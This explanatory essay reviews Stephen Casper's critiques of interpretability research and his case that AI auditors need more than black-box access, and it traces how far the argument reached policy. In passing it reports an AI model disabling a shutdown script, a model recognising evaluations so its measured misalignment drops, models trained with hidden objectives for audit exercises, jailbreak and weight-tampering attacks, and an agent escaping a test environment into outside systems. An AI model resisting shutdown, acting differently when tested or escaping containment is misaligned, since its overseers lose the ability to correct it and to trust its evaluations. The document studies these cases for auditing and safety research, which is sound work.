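SAEs did seem to be better in some cases, such as detecting personal information, although they lost when the data was only in English. A separate Manifold market on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the original ten outcomes by May 26, 2025, resolved "no". A "yes" would have required at least five of the seven outcomes that Casper considered unlikely, so the result is little evidence of whether SAEs are useful at all.

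### Who took up the argument

The clearest sign of Casper's influence came in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda, the first author, had defended the work on superposition in 2023. The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test that tracks progress towards a safety goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

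For example, the team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish its math problems or allow the shutdown. When they clarified in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they never needed to examine its internals. This approach is very close to what Casper had recommended in his parable about the biased classifier.

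In the post, the team thanks Casper for comments on a draft and lists him among nine people who "articulated these points before we did and influenced our thinking". They do not trace any particular idea to him. They give far more space to their own disappointment with SAEs, and they credit Shah with being right about many of these points well before the rest of the team.

In the 2026 position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. They cite Casper's third post on how weak evaluation holds back practical tools, and use his paper on latent adversarial training as an example of interpretability guiding model training. Their warning against "grading on a curve" also sounds like Casper, but they don't cite him for it. They say their framing draws partly on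 a 2025 workshop, and they discuss several earlier critics.

Segerie's 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is less closely connected to Casper. Segerie thanks him for feedback and, like him, argues that most things people want to do with interpretability are probably easier without it, but the essay began as a response to a list by Nanda. Another 2023 discussion, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, which included Greenblatt and Nanda, opens with the view that current work is "very far from being useful". Greenblatt had already expressed similar doubts in his comments on Casper's first post, so the agreement with Casper looks more like convergence than influence.

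Casper doesn't claim to have originated the idea. He has said that critics had been making the point for most of a decade, citing Zachary Lipton, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, among others. Kim is also on DeepMind's list of influences. Casper added concrete tests and public predictions, aimed at the part of the field most concerned with AI safety. He also reached that audience through a podcast, on which Filan (2023), who had worked with him at Berkeley, interviewed him about the sequence and the trojan benchmark. The people he criticized kept working with him. Nanda, Heimersheim and several Anthropic researchers were among his co-authors on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

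### The case for ambition and curiosity

Not everyone accepted the turn towards practical tasks. Leo Gao defended the older goal that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, and David Bau wrote in defense of curiosity. According to Orgad and colleagues, Bau argues that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights. One reader of DeepMind's post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. A rule that research must prove useful within about ten years might have discouraged them both.

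Google DeepMind's team concedes that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected research, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But the team says researchers already do plenty of it because they enjoy it. It suggests exploring freely for about two weeks and then looking for a task that would confirm any insight. That seems sensible for someone choosing a first project, but two weeks is very little time for a problem like superposition.

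Researchers also risk getting the worst of both approaches. According to *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, they can lose to simpler baselines while pursuing a metric, and learn nothing about how the model thinks. Casper's standard would catch the poor performance but not necessarily the lack of understanding.

Christopher Potts is more optimistic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), writing that technical innovation has been incredibly fast and that the number of success stories is rising quickly. He had earlier tried to persuade Casper that representation fine-tuning, an efficient way of adapting models that grew out of interpretability research, belonged in the fourth tier. Casper thought the point useful but wasn't convinced, because the research had inspired the method but hadn't supplied a specific insight into a model's workings. By that standard,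 a field could get little credit for research that helps engineers a good deal.

The best practical evidence comes from audits. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that its rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a "steering vector", a pattern in the model's activations associated with being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The vector itself might have made the model behave worse, which Google DeepMind considers unlikely but important to check. If it didn't, interpretability researchers repaired a real pre-release audit that had stopped working.

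Both sides can cite this example. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of investment in them. This supports Casper's insistence on baselines. But the project began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but less helpful during the research.

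Results from practice audits are mixed. In one exercise, three of four teams used SAEs and other methods to discover a hidden objective that Anthropic had trained into a model. DeepMind's team admired the work but noted that the teams' data included obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search. Anthropic has since developed a tool that describes a model's activations in plain language. Even without the training data, AI agents with this tool were better at finding the cause of a model's misbehavior than agents with baseline tools.

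Results were less encouraging in a broader test of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted hidden behavior. AI investigators succeeded most often with black-box tools. Interpretability tools helped on the easiest models, but the same tools often made the investigators worse on models with tougher training. Some tools pointed to the right behavior, but the investigators failed to make good use of them.

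## The case for giving AI auditors deeper access

Outside auditors can use interpretability tools only if a developer gives them access to the model's internals. As of early 2024, the publicly known external audits of leading proprietary models had relied on sending questions and reading the answers, with little other information. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that such limited access shouldn't become the norm. Governments were starting to rely on audits, and a poor audit can lead people to trust a system more than they should.

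Casper and Carson Ezell of Harvard organized the paper and were its main writers. Three of the 19 other authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would gain from better access to them.

### What each kind of access allows

Software testers already spoke of black-, grey- and white-box access. Casper and colleagues added "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box" access, and worked out which tests are possible with each:

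| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's replies to chosen inputs | Standard test sets, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model without copying its parameters | Attacks guided by gradients, disturbances to activations, interpretability, fine-tuning |
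| White-box | Everything inside the model, including a copy | The same tests as de facto white-box access |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, internal test results | Checks on data and methods, and tests that fill gaps in the developer's own |

A gradient measures how the output would shift with each small change to the input or the parameters, so an attack algorithm can use it to find changes that bring the model closer to a failure instead of guessing. An auditor with de facto white-box access can run every test that one with full white-box access can, so much of the dispute over trade secrets is about whether companies can set up de facto access. A company could also grant outside-the-box access by handing over its documents while keeping the model's internals closed, or the reverse.

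### What questions and answers can miss

If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, a black-box auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has learned to decline, or is behind a filter that catches the question. A developer who knows the test questions can also fix those answers without fixing the flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match their reasoning.

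Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot gives conservatives and liberals different advice. With black-box access, she could write 500 pairs of chats that differ only in the politics the user mentions, and compare the replies. If the replies differ, she has found the problem, but if they match, the model might still pander on a topic she didn't think of.

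With white-box access, she could record the model's activations during the chats and train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier did no better than chance, the activations probably wouldn't contain the information the model needs to pander on any topic. That would be stronger evidence than any number of matching replies.

In practice, her result would probably be less clear. Capable models usually represent what users tell them in their activations, so the classifier would probably succeed, but that wouldn't show that politics affects the model's advice. She would then have to remove the political signal from the activations and see whether the advice changed. This experiment tests the cause, which queries can't do, but it covers only the signal she has found. By the standard of Casper's interpretability posts, she should also check that it works better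 than an improved set of queries.

The argument for deeper access is easier to make for attacks. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, were prompts that people had first developed by using gradients to attack an open-weight model. This shows that white-box methods are powerful, but also that black-box auditors can use some of them. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. They want auditors to have both kinds, since people tend to write attacks in ordinary language, while gradient-based searches find gibberish strings that nobody would think to try.

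Outside-the-box access, which covers materials such as training data, internal test results and code, reveals different problems. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Auditors can use internal test results to see what the developer has already tested. The developer's code can also save them weeks of work, because fine-tuning a large model depends on settings that its engineers found through long trial and error.

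*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) discusses the same question but puts more weight on the advantages of black-box access, where auditors can only query the system. It treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access also works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks. The two papers are compatible, but the second doesn't settle when an auditor needs more access, which regulators have to decide.

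### Secrets, cost and competence

Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, or leak a model that criminals could misuse. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

- Technical: auditors run their tests through an interface while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. They could also develop tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one.
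- Physical: auditors work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.
- Legal: auditors accept confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

They add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

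The technical option needs the most work. Some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. Two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to protect both the model and the tests. The trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

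Besides leaks, deeper access carries the risk that a model will cause harm during testing. Auditors often need a version of the model without its safeguards to see how bad the worst case is. In July 2026, OpenAI took responsibility for an agent that had escaped a test environment during an evaluation and broken into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). An outside auditor with the same access would need containment at least as good as the developer's, and probably better than OpenAI's was.

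Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. Audits with continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. Large developers could afford that, but small ones might not be able to. Company staff would also have to spend time supervising the auditors.

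The objection about competence is harder to dismiss. After the nonprofit evaluator METR tested an Anthropic model, the company wrote that METR could have been more successful in finding concerning behavior with more help from Anthropic's engineers. But relying on a developer's help makes auditors less independent. Casper and colleagues also admit that white-box tools lag behind what auditors need. Interpretability tools often made AI investigators perform worse in the test of 56 models with planted behaviors, which suggests that the gap remains.

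The paper's appendix lists other ways an audit can fail. Companies can shop around for a lenient auditor, choose a narrow scope or influence the standards. Deeper access wouldn't prevent any of these, and Casper and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient.

### Estimating the worst case

In a follow-up study, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the claim that white-box access is useful even when the public will only ever query the model. An auditor who finds a harmful prompt knows that the model can behave at least that badly, but it may be capable of much worse. Auditors cannot try every prompt, because there are more possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. The researchers therefore borrowed a principle from safety engineering and tested models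 under more stress than they would expect in normal use, as engineers do with buildings.

The team used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, all trained to forget hazardous biology. They made 64 of them by applying eight unlearning methods and saving the model at eight stages of training for each method. The last was a public model from another team. The researchers attacked each version in 11 ways, five using prompts and six tampering with the model's activations or weights. They treated the prompt attacks as stand-ins for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

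On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran an attack whose details it kept from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models. Tampering results also improved predictions of the worst prompt attack. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83, so the predictions accounted for about 69% of the variation instead of 59%.

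The unlearning method with the best overall score cut the model's accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would produce. The best prompt attack raised accuracy only to 28%, so a black-box auditor would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering, however, raised accuracy to 66%.

For an open-weight model, 66% is the relevant figure. For a model that people can only query, it shows that the knowledge remains in the model, but it may greatly overstate what a user could extract. Che and colleagues describe fine-tuning as giving a conservative estimate, but one this conservative could lead a regulator to block a model that nobody could exploit. Fine-tuning should therefore supplement prompt attacks rather than replace them.

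All 65 versions came from one fairly small model, and most were stages of the same few training runs, so they were far from 65 independent tests. The team repeated the experiment on nine models, most of them trained to resist jailbreaks. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish whether the results of one method reliably predicted the results of the other.

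### What evaluation reports leave out

The 2024 paper also concluded that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked how often evaluators report this. They drew on 25 earlier papers to create a template covering who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors using the template also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

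They then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a thorough one. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how, but only 0.35 on access and resources. Seven of the 20 gave a minimal account of access or resources, and the rest gave none. The average was even lower, at 0.15, for how developers chose and paid the auditors. No report stated when its findings would go out of date, though developers often update their models.

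These scores measure openness, so a careful evaluation could score badly. A three-point scale is also crude, and an auditor could still lie on an audit card. Some of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and read them only at a high level, so audit cards may be most useful to other evaluators at first. Still, a reader who sees "no dangerous capabilities found" needs to know how long the evaluators had and whether they had access to the model's weights or could only chat with it.

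### The argument in policy documents

Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies. Only two called for evaluators to report their access and resources: a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the International AI Safety Report.

Casper helped write the second of these. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) again lists him as an author, along with Benjamin Bucknall, who also worked on the black-box paper. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) isn't independent evidence of his influence either, because Casper was one of its lead writers and it uses the International AI Safety Report as a main source. But more than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed or gave feedback, so his ideas at least had to be acceptable to a large and varied group.

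The EU code is a better test. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have independent outside evaluators assess their riskiest models unless a model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they can't find suitable evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), examples of adequate access include activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, reported that the drafters had discussed dropping outside evaluation but kept it in the final text.

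This is much of what Casper and colleagues wanted, and a notable change from 2021, when Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code. But the resemblance is weak evidence that this paper in particular influenced the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Activations and gradients are ordinary terms in machine learning, and the Code explains systemic risk by quoting the AI Act, not research papers. Others were also making the same case. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares black-box evaluation to doing biology without a microscope.

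The code also gives companies some discretion by calling for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative approaches. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, match those standards to black-, grey- and white-box access respectively. They suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, while a large jump in capabilities could call for white-box access. They cite the 2024 paper throughout, but Casper is one of the 2026 paper's five authors.

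He also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with several dozen others, not all of whom had to endorse every claim. In it, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors typically spend a few weeks and largely take the company's word. At the second, they spend months and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. The third requires white-box access and puts all of the company's activities in scope, and the fourth should hold up even if the company tries to cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its sample conclusion for the first level comes from a three-week evaluation through an ordinary query interface, which is close to what the 2024 paper called insufficient. The compromise is probably realistic, since Brundage and colleagues consider the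 top two levels infeasible for now.

Official British and American guidance shows less sign of uptake. Casper and colleagues sent their arguments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in response to its request for information. Staufer and colleagues found nothing in NIST's risk framework calling for auditors to report what access they had, but the framework dates from 2023, before Casper and colleagues' paper. They found no such call in the UK AI Security Institute's guidance either, although the institute's joint reports with its US counterpart did give minimal details of access.

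### Access in practice and in US bills

Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, often the same access as ordinary users. A few government institutes had seen models' written reasoning or internal documents. METR had reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach their lowest level. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

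Developers have been quicker to use deeper methods themselves. On September 30, Casper (2025) wrote on Bluesky that it was "cool to see" companies starting to report internal evaluations that used fine-tuning or interpretability. He mentioned the black-box paper, then almost two years old, but didn't claim to have caused the change. One example is Anthropic's attempt to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. This doesn't meet the paper's main demand, because the company is still checking its own model. By November, Casper had "essentially stopped paying attention" to companies' evaluation reports, which he considered far too easy to game.

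US law may eventually require more. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the bill, as introduced, would also override new state laws on third-party auditing but generally leave states their authority over AI's deployment and use.

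Two days earlier, Senator Mark Warner had introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press. If the 2024 paper is right, the value of either bill would depend on whether evaluators could do more than query the models.
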